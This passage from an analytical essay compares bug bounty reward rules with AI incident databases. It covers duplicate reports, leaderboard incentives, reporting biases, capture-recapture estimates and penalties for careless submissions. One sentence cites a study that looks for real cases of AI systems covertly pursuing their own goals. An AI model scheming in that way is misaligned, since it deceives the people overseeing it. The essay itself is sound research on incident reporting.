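Public programmes received 12,012 more valid reports than the year before but learned of only 36 more vulnerabilities. Across the platform, the share of valid reports that earned a reward fell from 36 to 16 percent, and the average payment per valid report fell by two-thirds, to $122.

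Newcomers bore most of this. In all of 2020, only 7 percent of valid reports from people who joined that year earned a reward. Among people who joined in 2017, the share rose from 43 percent in 2019 to 48 percent in 2020. The veterans were probably looking in places newcomers couldn't reach, such as private programmes, or finding bugs newcomers couldn't. More competition on a platform therefore doesn't have to discourage its best contributors.

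The share of valid reports that were first, rather than duplicates, fell by 30 percent in programmes that paid cash and by 70 percent in programmes that gave only points. These points can lead to private invitations, as HackerOne's reputation scores can, but the result still shows that a contest can attract many duplicates without paying cash.

More people can also bring many new findings. Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer (2025), in *Platform Openness*, studied 86 Bugcrowd programmes that went from private to public. These programmes received about 23 more reports a week than those that stayed private, including six new vulnerabilities and seven duplicates, though most of the surge faded within a month. That is roughly one extra duplicate for each extra finding, compared with more than 300 in the public programmes of spring 2020. The ratios probably differ because opening a programme gives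 the crowd a target most of its members have never searched, whereas the pandemic sent a larger crowd to nearly the same targets.

If this carries over to AI incidents, a contest that invites more people to search the same English-language news will mostly collect duplicates. A contest that gets people to search sources in a new language or a new set of court records should turn up more new incidents.

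### Paying only the first reporter

O'Hare and Shepherd (2020), in *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification*, argue that paying only the first hunter to report a flaw leads hunters to submit reports that lack essential details. While the company is asking the first hunter for more information, a second hunter may submit a fuller report, which counts as a duplicate even though it may be more useful. They contrast this with ordinary bug tracking, where developers encourage repeat reports because each may help explain the bug. Their argument draws on earlier research, and they did not measure how much detail gets lost.

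A bounty that pays only the first reporter can favour rough notes over full reports. Suppose the bounty is $500. A rough note takes one hour to write and has a 60 percent chance of arriving first, while a full report takes five hours and has a 30 percent chance. The rough note earns $300 on average and the full report $150. Some programmes pay a bonus for well-written reports, but here the bonus would have to be $500 to make the average earnings equal, and the full report would still take four more hours.

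*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) models bounties as a race for a single prize, in which each additional expert lowers the expected payoff for the others. In this model, each expert searches harder when fewer take part, but the group searches less overall.

A company could also pay later reporters something. Laszka, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *The Rules of Engagement for Bug Bounty Programs*, read the rules of 111 programmes on HackerOne and found that some state whether later reports of the same vulnerability can earn a partial reward. Bugcrowd's cash programmes give points for a valid duplicate. Rewarding duplicates reduces the pressure to report first, but if the partial reward is large, two friends can both report the same flaw to collect the extra payment.

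### More than one report of an incident

The AIID keeps later reports of the same event. When Paeth and colleagues studied it, it had more than 3,000 reports on about 750 incidents, or about four per incident. Under bug bounty rules, about three-quarters of those reports would have counted as duplicates and earned nothing.

Duplicate reports are worth keeping in the AI Incident Database (AIID) because its editors can't rerun an event to check what happened. Paeth and colleagues point out that the first account often lacks basic facts, such as how many people were harmed or how the system was configured. A later court filing may supply those facts or show that the first account was wrong.

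The value of an additional report depends on where its information came from. Five newspapers that reprint one agency story are one source, whereas a victim's account and a company's log are two. Counting reports gives each one equal weight, regardless of its source.

### What the tally rewards

The AIID's separate tallies of new incidents and total reports reward different behaviour. Suppose a voice-cloning scam hits 12 families in one month, and newspapers publish 20 articles about it:

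| What a submitter does | New incidents | Total reports |
|---|---|---|
| Files one incident with the best article | 1 | 1 |
| Files one incident and adds the other 19 articles | 1 | 20 |
| Files an incident for each family, with one article each | 12 | 12 |

A contributor wins the first ranking by splitting the scam and the second by adding every article, including the reprints. Picking out the three or four articles with independent information would probably be most useful, but it wins neither ranking.

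Editors can refuse reports that obviously split one incident into several, but many cases aren't obvious. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against many families. Paeth and colleagues describe a tension between treating this as one event and treating the harm to each family as its own incident. The AIID has records of long-running Russian disinformation campaigns and a separate record of one deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady. A submitter who prefers to count more incidents can often make a respectable argument for doing so without inventing anything.

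By mid-2015 the most prolific submitter on the Bugcrowd platform had sent in nearly 1,100 reports, of which 4 percent were accepted. Bugcrowd guessed that this person cared more about being known for the number of submissions than about money. But someone else led in points, with 431 submissions, because points also depended on how many reports were accepted and how serious they were.

### Are two chatbot failures one incident?

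Bug bounties have a fairly clear test for duplicates. *Preventing the growing costs of repeat and duplicate bug bounty submissions* (Barlow, 2025) quotes the chief hacker of Intigriti, a bounty platform, who asks whether the fix for the first report would also have fixed the second. If the company needs two fixes, the reports are not duplicates.

This test works poorly for chatbots. Suppose two lawyers in different cities file court papers citing cases that the same chatbot invented. Retraining the model might stop both errors or only one, and nobody outside the company could tell which change made the difference. The model may also have changed between the two filings.

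Even when two reports have the same cause, whether the second is waste or evidence depends on what the organiser is counting. The lawyers ran into one flaw, so a bounty should pay once. But two clients were harmed in separate cases, so an incident database has good reason to count two incidents.

The AIID has proposed a middle category, the "variant", for an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as one already on record. Variants would let the database record repeated failures without a full entry for each. Anyone running a leaderboard would then have to decide how many points a variant earns. If it earns none, few people who care about rank will report another invented citation, although the number of repeats helps to show how common the problem is. If it earns as many as a new incident, people can collect points every week by setting up a news alert for "fake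 citations".

An editor often can't tell whether two incidents have the same cause. Paeth and colleagues give the example of crashes involving the same model of self-driving car, where published accounts frequently lack the technical details to distinguish one failure from another.

### Matching reports by software

Software can help find the incident a new report belongs to. A typical program turns each text into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, so texts about similar things get similar lists. It then compares the new report with every existing incident and shows the editor the closest ones.

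There appear to be no published figures on how accurately programs match duplicate reports of AI incidents. A program would need to be very accurate to merge records without an editor. With about 1,800 incidents on record, one that wrongly matched a new report to just 1 percent of unrelated incidents would produce about 18 false matches for each report, alongside at most one correct match. An editor could still use those matches as a shortlist. Similar wording is also a poor guide, since two stories about invented citations may read almost identically but concern different courts.

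The AIID could measure the program's accuracy using its own records. Its editors have matched thousands of reports to incidents by hand, so a researcher could hide those matches and count how often the program's shortlist includes the right incident. The records that editors later merged would be a harder test, because a person missed those matches the first time.

Missing a duplicate inflates the incident count, while wrongly merging two reports hides a real incident in the record of another. Wrong merges are harder to notice later, so an editor should approve every merge.

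### Estimating what nobody has reported

Duplicates can also help estimate how many failures remain unreported. Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, then make a second catch and count how many have marks.

Suppose two independent groups test the same AI system. The first finds 60 flaws, the second finds 40, and 12 flaws are on both lists. The second group found 12 of the first group's 60, or 20 percent. If it also found 20 percent of all the flaws, its 40 findings are a fifth of the total, so the total is

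60 × 40 / 12 = 200

Together the groups found 88 different flaws (60 + 40 − 12), which leaves an estimated 112 unfound. An organiser who threw away the 12 duplicates could not make this estimate.

The estimate is rough even when everything goes well. With an overlap of only 12, a standard small-sample formula gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 120 to 265. The estimate also depends on correct matching. If the organiser missed three of the 12 matches, it would rise to 267.

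The method assumes that the two groups search independently, that no flaws appear or disappear in the meantime, and that a flaw found by the first group is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. A leaderboard violates the last assumption because everyone who wants points looks for the easy flaws.

For example, suppose a system really has 200 flaws, 40 easy and 160 hard. The first group finds 30 of each kind, and the second finds 24 easy flaws and 16 hard ones. That is still 60 and 40. But the first group has found three-quarters of the easy flaws, so about 18 of the second group's 24 will be repeats, along with about 3 of its 16 hard ones. The overlap is 21 instead of 12, and the estimate is

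60 × 40 / 21 ≈ 114

The groups have found 79 different flaws, so the organiser would conclude that only about 35 remain, when the real number is 121. Someone could make the same mistake about the public programmes of spring 2020, where about 93 percent of valid reports were duplicates. That may only have meant that few vulnerabilities beginners could find were left, rather than few vulnerabilities of any kind.

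Contest rules can also push the estimate the other way. The AIID's queue is public, so someone who sees an incident there may not submit it again. A hunter who learns that a bug is already known has no financial reason to report it either. The overlap then looks smaller than it was, and the estimate comes out too high. An organiser who sees only the submissions can't tell which of these effects is larger.

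A separate exercise would give a better estimate than leaderboard data. An organiser could ask two groups to test the same hospital chatbot without seeing each other's results, and pay both for every valid flaw, even if the other group also found it. The groups would still overlap too much on the easy flaws, so it would be safer to treat the result as a minimum. Giving them entirely separate sources would not solve this. If one group read only court filings and the other only medical journals, they might have no incidents in common, and the formula, which divides by the number of shared incidents, would give no estimate.

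## Do rewards skew the record toward newsworthy failures?

The record of AI failures is heavily skewed toward newsworthy ones, but most of that skew comes from the press and would exist without rewards. Nobody appears to have tested whether leaderboards or prizes make it worse.

A failure usually enters the AIID only after somebody, normally a journalist, publishes an account of it, somebody submits that account, and an editor accepts it. A reward for submitters mainly affects which published accounts they submit, unless it persuades them to investigate and publish something themselves.

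Many failures are missed even earlier. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) starts with whether anyone notices the harm and realises that an AI system caused it. Someone who is refused a loan may never learn that software scored the application, and so would not know to tell a journalist about it.

### What the press leaves out

Agarwal and Nene (2025) found in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* that the eight websites with the most reports in the AIID in May 2024 all published in English. The Guardian led with 143, followed by The Verge with 95 and The New York Times with 94. The eight sites supplied 632 reports, roughly a fifth of the database, and more than a thousand other sites supplied the rest. But Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), who analysed 962 AIID incidents in *From Incidents to Insights*, note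 that the database's media reports are almost all in English.

The AIID had no field for country, but the AIAAIC repository did. Of AIAAIC's 905 incidents, 47 percent concerned the United States alone. The United Kingdom had 59 incidents and India had 21. India has about 20 times as many people, so the British figure per person is about 60 times as high. Differences in AI use may explain some of this gap, but they would have to be enormous to explain all of it.

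Rewards are an unlikely cause of the skew toward newsworthy failures, because AIAAIC is not known to offer any. The OECD's automated monitor also relies mainly on English-language sources, according to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which studied 1,331 incidents involving children, drawn from AIAAIC, the OECD monitor and the AIID. The AIID's leaderboard could have added some skew, but most of the gaps in the record would remain without it.

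Journalists also need an event to report. A child's growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces one, so *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* warns that databases probably undercount slow harms. Every incident in that study was recorded through a third party, such as a reporter or a regulator, and none included a child's own account. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for real cases of AI systems covertly pursuing their own goals, reports that news stories favour deaths and human drama over non-fatal technical misbehaviour.

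Mengesha and colleagues give an invented example of a failure that databases would miss. A credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people from certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to sue, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone describing the pattern.

Much of what reaches the AIID is deliberate misuse. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to classify the database's incidents and labelled about half of them intentional. The most common purpose of the AI systems involved was making deepfake videos. Nobody knows what share of all AI harm these videos cause, but they are unusually easy to notice because the people who make them often want an audience.

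Large technology companies also appear often. Richards and colleagues listed 16 prominent companies and found at least one of them as developer or deployer in 35 percent of incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. This is plausible but hard to prove, because a company with a billion users should have more incidents than one with a thousand. Testing it would require data on how much people use each company's systems, which companies seldom publish in enough detail.

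A regulator's records give a better idea of how much the AIID misses. According to CSET, more than 736 crashes linked to Tesla's Autopilot had been reported by 2023. In March 2025, Richards and colleagues found 41 Tesla crash incidents in the main group they examined, about one for every 18 crashes in the earlier count. The true gap may be smaller, because one AIID entry can cover several crashes and many of the 736 were presumably minor. But the press follows self-driving cars closely, so coverage of faulty hiring software is probably worse.

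Some industries capture a much larger share of their incidents. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that US aviation authorities learn of 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most of those reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. AI incident databases depend largely on the news, and combining them doesn't change that. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) pools three datasets, and all 9,705 of its articles come from news media.

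News coverage also takes time. The AI Incident Database charts its reporting lag, the gap between an incident and the first published report of it. Richards and colleagues describe a case in which AI-generated nude images of girls at a New Jersey high school reportedly circulated among pupils in summer 2023, but the school only learned of them in October. A leaderboard could hardly have shortened that delay, but it might shorten the time between a report's publication and its submission to the database, which the chart leaves out.

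### What submitters and editors let through

By about May 2026, the AIID had received 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Judging by their correspondence with the database, most contributors find incidents passively, by reading an article, which they then submit (Mengesha and colleagues). Some set up keyword alerts or use translation tools to search the foreign press. Passive contributors will tend to submit the kinds of incidents their news sources choose to cover, whether or not anyone rewards them.

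Because more than half of all submissions came from Atherton, the mix of incidents depends heavily on where one person looks. Richards and colleagues also found seven incidents involving ShotSpotter, a system that US police use to locate gunfire. They suspected the number partly reflected a small team of editors who had submitted many of the reports. There is no sign that the editors submitted these reports, or that Atherton searched the Kosovan press, to gain rank.

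The number of articles attached to an incident is also a poor guide to its importance. The AIID's founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), observed that incidents with more reports are typically more damaging or sensational. Richards and colleagues are more sceptical, because one prolific submitter often adds most of the articles. One such submitter said they stop adding articles when new ones contain nothing interesting or when time runs out.

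Editors also struggle with slow, widespread harms because they want a specific event, but they sometimes accept such cases. Paeth and colleagues describe an entry on YouTube, whose recommendations reportedly showed more election-fraud videos to people who already doubted the result. It was unclear whether any individual viewer had been harmed, but the editors took the broader view that the system could harm society. Still, even a lenient editor can only accept what somebody has published.

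### How a leaderboard could add to the skew

Multitask theory predicts that a leaderboard will skew the record towards incidents that are easy to find. Suppose it takes ten minutes to submit a news article and 20 hours to document an unpublicised failure by obtaining records, interviewing the people affected and publishing the findings. In those 20 hours, someone could submit 120 articles and, if each described a new incident, earn 120 times as much credit on the leaderboard.

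The AIID also credits each incident to whoever first submitted a report of it, and researchers can cite that person as they would a paper's author. Paeth and colleagues, for example, cite "Anonymous" for an entry about a Tesla that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. Credit for being first favours people who watch the major news sites, where new incidents are easiest to spot.

But more submissions don't always mean more skew. Suppose the press covers 100 prominent and 100 obscure incidents in a month, and people submit 50 of the prominent ones and 10 of the obscure ones. Prominent incidents then make up 83 percent of submissions. If a leaderboard raises submissions to 90 prominent and 12 obscure incidents, that share rises to 88 percent. If it raises them to 90 and 40, the share falls to 69 percent.

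The share of newsworthy failures could fall because only one person gets credit for each new incident. Once others have claimed the famous cases, anyone who wants more credit has to look elsewhere, as bug hunters do when a programme's easy bugs run out. But easy AI incidents may never run out, since deepfake scams alone keep producing new cases that anyone with a news alert can find.

Public credit might also attract specialists who know where to look for obscure failures. In May 2024, the AIID's top seven submitters included a contributor from CSET with 49 incidents and Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, with 29. But both had professional reasons to collect incidents, so they may have contributed just as much without a leaderboard.

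The AIID's leaderboard may be too weak an incentive to skew the record much. Agarwal and Nene submitted an incident to see how the process worked and listed the incentive for reporting as "none", although the home page had a leaderboard around that time. Most submitters have sent in only one report, according to Richards and colleagues, so few can be competing for rank.

To test whether rewards skew the record, researchers could hide the leaderboard from some new contributors at random and compare how many incidents each group finds in local newspapers, court records and foreign-language sources. This would be a better test than comparing high-ranking volunteers with one-time submitters, because people who submit a lot may also read different sources.

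### What publicity does to drug reports

The closest measured parallel is in drug safety, where regulators collect voluntary reports of suspected side effects. Publicity can prompt people to report cases they otherwise wouldn't have, an effect researchers call *stimulated reporting*.

*The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* tracked reports in New Zealand about venlafaxine, an antidepressant, after a switch to a generic version. The national monitoring centre received an average of 6 reports a month before any news coverage, 25.5 after print stories, and 79.25 during the four months of television coverage. The television average was thirteen times the average before coverage, although the monthly figures varied widely.

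The extra reports may have described real symptoms that the stories caused, because people who expect side effects sometimes feel them. Researchers call this the nocebo effect. Similarly, a story about a chatbot that gives out dangerous instructions may lead readers to try it themselves, which would produce new failures as well as new reports.

Voluntary reports don't show how many people took a drug without trouble, so researchers often compare shares of reports instead. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024) explain one common measure, the proportional reporting ratio, in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*:

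PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

In this formula, a is the number of reports that link the drug to the side effect, and b is the number of other reports about the drug. c and d are the same two counts for all other drugs. A ratio of 1 means the side effect makes up the same share of reports for this drug as for the others. A common threshold for looking more closely is a ratio of 2 or more, with at least three reports and a statistical test.

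This measure adjusts for a drug's popularity but not for publicity about one side effect. Suppose 20 of a drug's 1,000 reports mention suicidal thoughts, as do 2,000 of the 100,000 reports about other drugs. Both shares are 2 percent, so the ratio is 1. If news stories triple the drug's reports of suicidal thoughts to 60, their share rises to 60/1,040, or 5.8 percent. The ratio rises to 2.9, which makes the drug look suspicious even if nothing about it has changed.

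Researchers usually check for this by comparing reports from before and after the publicity and seeing whether similar drugs show the same change. In July 2023, the European Medicines Agency began reviewing suicidal thoughts among users of GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. *Psychiatric Safety Signals of GLP-1 Receptor Agonists* found that psychiatric reports about these drugs rose after the review began, with no comparable rise for other drugs.

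That pattern fits stimulated reporting, but it would also fit a real problem that more GLP-1 users were starting to experience. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only reports from health professionals. The link with suicidal thoughts became stronger, so they concluded that the drugs might have a real effect in addition to the effect of publicity on reporting.

Other evidence points towards publicity. *Postmarket safety profile of suicide/self-injury for GLP-1 receptor agonist* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) used US data that ended just before the European review and found 534 reports of suicide or self-injury, a much smaller share than for other drugs. *Reporting patterns of suicide- and self-injury-related events involving liraglutide, semaglutide, and tirzepatide* reports that a later analysis combining 12 studies found no significant difference in suicidal thoughts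 or suicides between patients on GLP-1 drugs and those on other treatments.

A contest for AI failures could have a similar effect, especially if it had a theme. If an organiser offered prizes for chatbot failures in March, chatbots would probably make up a larger share of that month's reports, and hiring algorithms a smaller one. Researchers could exclude March's reports or separately analyse those from people who didn't enter. The second method is imperfect, since EyeWire players who stayed out of its contests also did more on contest days. A contest's effect should be much smaller than the one in New Zealand, because no incident database has the audience of a national television news programme.

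### How the count can double while AI stays the same

Suppose people use a chatbot 10 million times a month, and one use in 10,000 goes seriously wrong. Journalists cover 4 percent of these failures, submitters pick up 40 percent of the covered ones, and editors accept 75 percent of the submissions. The table shows what happens to the database when one of these numbers changes:

| What changes | Failures | In the press | Submitted | Added to the database |
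|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 40 | 16 | 12 |
| A contest doubles the share that submitters pick up | 1,000 | 40 | 32 | 24 |
| Journalists cover twice the share of failures | 1,000 | 80 | 32 | 24 |
| People use the chatbot twice as much | 2,000 | 80 | 32 | 24 |
| The chatbot fails twice as often per use | 2,000 | 80 | 32 | 24 |

The chatbot has become less reliable only in the last row, but someone who sees only the final column can't tell that row from the three above it. The contest doubles the count without revealing any of the 960 failures that journalists missed.

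People read counts as if they measured how often AI fails. CSET began its explainer by stating that AI incidents had occurred with growing frequency, and cited the growth of the AIID as an illustration. The claim may well be true, since far more people use AI than a decade ago, but the growth of the database can't establish it. A falling count can also mislead. The AIID took in fewer reports in 2022, but *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes the drop to a limitation in data collection rather than a real decline in incidents.

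Mengesha and colleagues show how much a count of reported incidents can differ from the rate at which they occur. They looked for incidents in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and found 2 in the AIID for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Only six of the 12 were individual cases, and the others were safety tests or broad accounts of many users.

They then estimated the underlying numbers for the United States, using OpenAI's figures on how often its users show signs of suicidal intent and how well its models respond:

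| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching incidents in the AIID | 2 | 12 |
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful or inadequate response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with such a response | 60% | 33% |

The incident count rose sixfold, while the estimated number of bad responses rose by about two-thirds and their rate per conversation fell by almost half.

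The estimate is rough because it assumes that every chatbot behaves like ChatGPT. Companion chatbots, which are popular with teenagers, may respond much worse. Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors of up to about a factor of two. They estimated a 59 percent chance that use rose but harm per conversation did not, and a 10 percent chance that both rose. In the remaining cases, the trend was unclear.

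The count from the OECD's monitor was different again, with 8 matching entries in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After removing repeats and general stories, Mengesha and colleagues were left with one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. Automated collection avoids any distortion from rewards, but it can introduce others. The monitor's software, for example, processes news in four-day windows, so it can record later coverage of the same death as a new incident.

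Incident counts are still useful as a minimum if somebody has removed the duplicates and mistaken entries. They can also show trends if the biases stay the same. A database that always misses 95 percent of failures will still record twice as many when the number of failures doubles. Starting or ending a contest breaks that condition because it changes the share of failures that reaches the database.

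To compare two companies, a researcher also needs to know how much people use their products. Suppose one company has 20 recorded incidents in 100 million uses, and another has 5 in 10 million. The second company's recorded rate is 2.5 times the first's, even though it has fewer incidents. Comparing the rates is fair only if the press, submitters and editors are equally likely to pick up failures at both companies, which is doubtful when one is famous and the other isn't.

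Better incident reporting would hardly help with some harms. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and company data for harms that are very common, such as sexual deepfakes, or too private for people to report. Few people would send their own conversations about suicide to a public database, whatever the reward.

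## Which reward rules limit the damage?

The best rules penalize careless reports without making careful ones much harder to send. Bug bounty platforms introduced many new rules in 2025 and 2026, after AI made reports easy to write, but they have published almost nothing about the results. Most of the evidence therefore comes from mathematical models and the wording of the rules.

In the threshold model, a rule can change the cost of a report, the penalty for a bad one or the reward for a good one. It can also limit how many reports someone may send.

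| Rule | What it changes | Whom it may put off |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit lost for careless reports | Penalty | People without spare money |
| Non-refundable fee | Cost | Everyone, including people with valid reports |
| Required proof | Cost, especially for invented flaws | People who can't safely demonstrate the harm |
| Cap on reports | Number of attempts | Productive newcomers |
| Ban or suspension | Penalty, in lost future rewards | People who fear an unfair ban |
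| Identity check | Ability to start again with a new account | Anonymous reporters |
| Lower pay for newcomers | Reward | Skilled newcomers |

### Deposits, fees and proof

Cantina, a bug bounty platform, lets companies require a deposit with each report. In its example of a $100 deposit, the reporter gets the money back if the report is valid or merely out of scope, but loses it if the report is low-effort or AI-generated. Under an earlier version of the rules, *Deposits for Bounty Submissions*, reporters also lost the deposit if they deliberately exaggerated a flaw's severity.

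In the earlier example, the bounty was $500, a report cost $5 to write, and the threshold was 1 percent. The $100 deposit raises that threshold. A careful reporter might lose the deposit on one in ten rejected reports, an average penalty of $10 per rejection, which raises the threshold to 15/510, or about 3 percent. Someone who pastes in raw AI output might lose it on nine in ten, which raises the threshold to 95/590, or about 16 percent.

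The deposit therefore works well only if reviewers can tell carelessness from honest error. Whether a report is AI-generated is a poor test, because many good reports now involve AI. Bugcrowd's *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation* argues against rejecting AI-assisted reports for this reason, and adds that nobody can detect them reliably. The platform also has a conflict of interest because it keeps the deposits it takes, according to Oyama and colleagues.

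The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, instead charges a nonrefundable fee. Reporters must destroy a small amount of cryptocurrency with each submission. This filter is less selective because accurate reporters pay too, but the foundation gains nothing by rejecting a report.

The foundation also discards any report without a reproducible proof. For a bug in the software that runs the network, the reporter must usually recreate the failure on a small private copy of the network. Testing one piece of code in isolation is not enough, because other parts of the system might prevent the failure. GitHub's *Raising the bar* also tells newcomers to prepare a working demonstration before submitting.

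Proof is probably the best of these three filters for software, because someone who has found a real bug has often already done much of the work of proving it, and nobody can demonstrate an imaginary one. But reviewers can ask for too much proof. Oyama and colleagues describe a complaint by the security company GitGuardian that reviewers closed its reports of leaked private keys without payment because they wanted proof that could only come from an actual attack.

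Proof requirements are harder to apply to AI incidents. A rejected loan applicant can't rerun the lender's model, and nobody should have to repeat dangerous medical advice to show that it was harmful. An incident database could instead ask for a working link and the passage that shows an AI system was involved. Software could check both before an editor reads the submission.

### Caps, bans and second accounts

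A cap on the number of reports makes people choose which ones to send. Someone with one strong report and nine doubtful ones will send the strong one if only one is allowed. Immunefi, a bounty platform for blockchain software, limits new accounts to one report every 24 hours until they earn their first payment, according to Oyama and colleagues.

Code4rena, which runs contests to find flaws in blockchain software, ties its caps to accuracy. According to Code4rena's *Signal metrics*, a contestant's score is the share of their high- and medium-risk submissions that judges accept. Contestants have no score until they have made three such submissions in finished contests.

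| Accuracy score | Submissions per contest | With verified identity and tax details |
|---|---|---|
| None, or below 20% | 1 | 2 |
| 20% to just under 40% | 2 | 10 |
| 40% or more | 10 | No limit |

A newcomer who finds five serious flaws can therefore report at most two of them. But people in the top 50 on any of three other platforms' leaderboards can ask Code4rena for the highest caps in their first three contests. Rank on those leaderboards has a practical use, unlike rank in the AI Incident Database (AIID).

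Code4rena's accuracy score may encourage exaggeration because it leaves out submissions that judges downgrade to low risk, although the platform says this discourages exaggeration. Someone with 4 accepted submissions out of 10 has a score of 40 percent. If they label five minor flaws as serious and judges downgrade all five, the score stays at 40 percent, whereas counting them as misses would cut it to 27 percent. The platform expects to change the formula.

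In early 2026, Bugcrowd's queue grew by 334 percent in three weeks. Bugcrowd traced some of the submitting accounts to security firms that seemed to be using its reviewers to train AI systems. The firms sent thin reports from many accounts and recorded which ones reviewers accepted. Rejections are useful to such a firm too, because each one gives the AI another labelled example. If a verdict is worth more to the firm than a report costs to produce, the firm gains by submitting even with no chance of acceptance, so cutting the bounty would not stop it.

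Bugcrowd responded in March with permanent bans for mass submission. It also said it would review accounts that sent ten invalid reports in a row and suspend them for 30 days if the cause was unchecked AI output. Accounts with ten invalid reports in total would have to provide proof of identity. But people can open new accounts, so someone with 50 could send nine invalid reports from each, 450 in total, without reaching either ten-report limit.

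Accounts did rotate in this way, and Bugcrowd made identity checks compulsory for its managed bounty programmes from May. It left other reporting channels open to unverified people. Bugcrowd also limited most people to five open reports at a time, exempting those with a good record, according to its *Submission Limits for MBB Programs*. The limit keeps the queue under control, but it also restricts honest reporters when reviewing is slow. If each report takes two weeks to process, someone under the limit can send only about ten a month.

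Identity checks would be a bad fit for the AIID. They would stop people from evading a ban, but they could also deter employees from exposing their employer and people from reporting private harms. The database has 934 anonymous reports, so the loss might be large.

Some programmes make new reporters earn access. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) sets a minimum "Signal" of 1.0, which is a hacker's average change in reputation per report. Someone whose reports are all either resolved (+7) or not applicable (−5) needs at least half of them resolved to reach 1.0. Since February 2026, people with no score have had to contact the Node.js security team through a chat channel instead.

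GitHub's *Next chapter* (2026) describes a gentler version. Newcomers can send up to four reports while they build a record. In July GitHub also cut the rewards in its public programme and created a better-paid one for people who have proved themselves:

| Severity | Public programme | Invitation-only programme | Findings needed for an invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | 7 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | 4 |
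| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | 1 |

This fits the evidence from Google, where higher pay had its clearest effect on experienced bug hunters and valuable bugs. The invitation also gives newcomers a reason to care about quality before they earn much. But people can qualify with seven minor findings, through persistence rather than skill.

### Paying people to check their own work

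There appears to be only one published before-and-after figure for rules like these. HackerOne reported that the share of invalid submissions fell from 54 percent to about 25 percent after it introduced accuracy requirements and rate limits. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) cites this figure and warns that strict rules can also reduce the number of valid reports.

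You can't tell from the percentage of invalid submissions whether the rules also reduced the number of valid ones. Suppose 46 of 100 submissions were valid before the rules took effect. If the rules kept all 46 and left 15 invalid ones, about 25 percent would be invalid. If they kept only 23 valid ones and left 8 invalid ones, the share would be almost the same, but the company would have lost half of its useful reports.

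Laszka and colleagues built a model to explain why hackers send so many invalid reports. A hacker spends time t finding possible vulnerabilities and time v checking them. The search produces D(t) possible vulnerabilities, a fraction Φ of which are real, and the hacker checks I(v) of them. The hacker reports everything except the ones that checking has ruled out, which gives

valid reports = Φ D(t)

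invalid reports = (1 − Φ)(D(t) − I(v))

Without a penalty for invalid reports, the hackers in this model never check anything, because checking takes work and doesn't increase their bounties. Suppose there are 20 possible vulnerabilities, of which 4 are real. A hacker who checks none of them sends 4 valid reports and 16 invalid ones. A hacker who checks half sends 4 valid reports and, on average, 8 invalid ones. Both earn the same bounties, so raising the bounty doesn't encourage checking.

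"Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms" compares three remedies: a minimum accuracy, a limit on the number of reports, and a fixed deduction from a hacker's earnings for each invalid report. With the deduction, hackers keep checking their reports until one more check would take time worth more than the deduction it would save.

In the simulation, an hour of a hacker's time and the processing of one report each cost 1, and 20 percent of the possible vulnerabilities are real. The two kinds of hacker differ only in how quickly they can check their reports. The formulas imply that the fast checkers start checking once the deduction exceeds about 0.06, and the slow ones only above 0.5. At a deduction of 0.3, the fast checkers would check their reports, while the slow ones would accept the deduction and spend their time searching. A minimum accuracy requirement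 instead holds everyone to the same standard, including the slow checkers.

At its best setting, the deduction improved the organisation's outcome by 52 percent, compared with 31 percent for the accuracy minimum and 13 percent for the limit on reports. When all the hackers were fast checkers, the accuracy minimum did about as well as the deduction (70 and 69 percent), so the deduction's advantage comes from differences between hackers. The limit on reports was also easy to set badly, because a limit that was too tight reduced useful work.

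These percentages come from invented values, but the mechanism is plausible and applies to the AIID, whose leaderboard doesn't reward checking either. Laszka and colleagues also found that all three rules can backfire when bounties are low, because hackers stop taking part. Unpaid volunteers may be especially likely to quit.

### When entry costs backfire

Oyama and colleagues study what happens when a rule puts off capable people. In their model, expert researchers and attackers race to find the same severe bugs. Experts join a programme until the expected gain from taking part, π, has fallen to the cost of entry, c:

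π(n) = c

Here n is the number of experts. With a higher entry cost, fewer experts take part. Attackers never submit a report, so they don't pay it. They therefore win more of the races, and the company suffers more damage but has fewer reports to process and fewer bounties to pay.

In the main example, a stricter rule cuts the number of experts from about 26 to 9. If triage costs nothing, the company's total cost rises from 13.10 to 14.28 in the model's units. If β is the triage burden created by each unit of the experts' searching, the change in cost is

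1.18 − 5.58β

The rule hurts the company when β is below about 0.21 and helps it when β is higher. This threshold tends to rise with the cost of a successful attack, so companies with the most to lose should be the most cautious about entry costs.

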